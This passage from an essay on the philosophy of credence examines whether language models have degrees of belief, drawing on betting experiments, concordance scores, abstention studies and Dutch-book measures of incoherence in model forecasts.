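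The main measure of success was concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Each pair consists of two cases to which the model responded differently, such as one patient it would screen and one it wouldn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not improve the predictions.

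For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Predictive power here means the improvement over guessing, which gives a concordance of 0.5. If the stated probability gave a concordance of 0.86 and the other responses together gave 0.90, the percentage would be 0.36/0.40, or 90 per cent.

The method also gives the value of z at which a model is as likely to act as not. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this was close to the threshold in the instructions, regardless of how the researchers framed the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, much as Ann's dislike of losing money lowered the price she would pay for a bet on rain.

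These results bear most directly on interpretationism, Smolin and Wilder's starting point. A single credence per case, combined with simple preferences, predicts the best models' decisions very well. The predictions stayed accurate for a form of question or a domain that the researchers left out when fitting the formula, which would be surprising if each type of prompt triggered its own habit. But the results do not show that anything inside the network corresponds to z, as Ramsey's account would require.

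In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case and then state a probability several times after each one. The preceding reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in these probabilities. This complicates the question of what has the credence, because two sessions with the same network can reason differently about the same case and end up with different credences.

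*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines reasoning by using probes to read what an agent's network represents about its surroundings. It measures how far each action falls short of the best one, given the decoded belief and the agent's apparent preferences. Reasoning reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so the agents acted more in line with their beliefs, although the decoded beliefs became less definite. This is closer to what Ramsey and the primitivists would want, provided the probes really detect beliefs.

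### Why the studies seem to disagree

Pal and colleagues found models betting against their own forecasts, while Smolin and Wilder could predict models' bets from a single number. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Suppose a model responds to four offers of a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1:

| Stated probability | Best response | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Decline | Decline |
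| 40% | Accept | Decline |
| 60% | Accept | Decline |
| 80% | Accept | Accept |

This model gives the best response only half the time. But a formula with a threshold of 70 per cent predicts all four responses, and the concordance is 1 because the model accepted only the bet with the highest stated probability. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that states 60 per cent and refuses such a bet. They suggest that it may have a coherent degree of belief but fail to convert that belief into decisions on the scale the prompt requires.

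This interpretation is reasonable but generous. If Ann said she was 60 per cent sure of rain but refused to pay £0.35 for a ticket worth £1 if it rained, we would explain her refusal by her attitude to betting or doubt that she was 60 per cent sure. We should treat a model the same way. A fitted threshold describes the discrepancy but doesn't show which explanation is right.

The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder put the relevant evidence in every prompt and offered bets at fixed odds, while Pal and colleagues asked about world events and revealed the market's estimate only when it was time to bet. No threshold in the three-domain study was above a third, so it did not test whether a model that is 80 per cent confident will hold back when it needs to be 91 per cent confident, which is where the models in the abstention study failed. Refusing to answer may also go against a model's training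 in a way that choosing between two listed options does not.

Finally, the models differed, and capability seems to matter. GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer than GPT-4o, and in the three-domain study, weaker models were less predictable and more easily swayed by the wording. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports a similar gap among Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models playing card games and other games with hidden information. When the models' moves responded to the state of the game, Qwen's moves were the best response to its stated belief more often than random moves would have been, by a margin of 0.19. The margin was 0.17 for Mistral, and OLMo did slightly worse than chance.

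But newer models are not consistent in everything. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both newer than GPT-4o, kept answering even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. We would learn more by giving the strongest models the Metaculus bets and scoring the same responses both ways.

### Guaranteed profit from inconsistent forecasts

De Finetti's theorem offers a different test, since a set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody could make a Dutch book by trading at them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They showed each model a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 days and asked about z, the next day's return divided by the stock's recent volatility. They split the possible values of z into four ranges and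 asked for the probability that z would fall in each combination of one, two or three ranges. This made 14 questions, each asked in a separate session.

In one case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. An opponent with a total stake of 1 could make these trades:

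| Opponent's trade | Cash now | If z is between −1 and 1 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a third of a ticket on −1 to 0 and a third of a ticket on 0 to 1 | −0.2611 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Sells a third of a ticket on −1 to 1 | +0.2722 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 |

More precisely, he keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.01113, whatever happens to the stock. Andrews and Sarkar used the largest profit of this kind as their measure of incoherence. This profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, if we measure an adjustment by the largest change to any one probability. Here, raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and reducing the highest by the same amount would make them coherent.

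The average profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's figure means that at least one of its answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points, on average, to make them coherent. The models differed far less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, notes unrelated to the stock, such as one about the user's phone battery being at 70 per cent, made its forecasts less coherent. Random variation does not seem to be the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

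When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. A model that sees all the questions together can make its answers add up, so this result may reflect the model's arithmetic more than its credences, much as the bets of Kyburg's bettors were more consistent than their opinions.

The probability a model gives also depends on how researchers extract it. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by an average of 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of the first token, and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. The first-token probabilities tended to add up to less than 1, and the stated ones to more. If both methods measured the same credence, at least one distorted it.

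Incoherence rules out credences only on strict accounts. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and other models of the time broke the laws of probability in patterns similar to those in human judgement. Most philosophers would not conclude from such errors that people have no credences. Coherence doesn't establish much either. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. They add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

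### Bets without stakes

No model in these experiments could win or lose anything. The models read in the Metaculus prompt that no real money would change hands, and in the kidney disease prompt they had to say whether they would recommend accepting a bet for points. A model bets in such an experiment by writing that it bets. The studies mostly compare one piece of text with another, and neither the stated probability nor the bet involves handing over money.

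A bet like this lacks both a real consequence and evidence that the model cares about the outcome. Researchers could provide a real consequence by connecting the model to a trading account, so that its output moved money. But the losses would fall on the account's owner and would not show whether the model wanted to avoid them. Yamin and colleagues say that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation and hard to justify assuming that it has any particular utility function, so their tests allow for any utilities.

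Without such a want, a model would be like the Zen monk, whose choices reveal nothing about his confidence. But the best models' choices vary with the evidence and the odds, and in each case they are consistent with a single probability.

Elliott answered the example of the monk by varying a person's desires while keeping her beliefs fixed, which suggests why such tests might still be informative. A prompt that specifies the payoffs does something similar, because it sets what the model should treat as good and bad. When Smolin and Wilder changed the odds from 2:1 to 19:1, they in effect gave the model new desires and checked whether the same credence would explain what it did.

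The comparison with a human adviser makes this more plausible. A doctor's recommendation of a kidney test can show how likely she thinks the disease is, even though she loses nothing if her patient turns out to be healthy. She needs only to want to advise the patient well and to treat the harms the patient describes as if they mattered.

A language model that reliably follows instructions might have something that plays this role, at least where its recommendations change as they should when the payoffs change. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this in the three-domain study. The models that kept answering when a mistake would lose them 100 points did not, so their answers are poor evidence of how confident they were.
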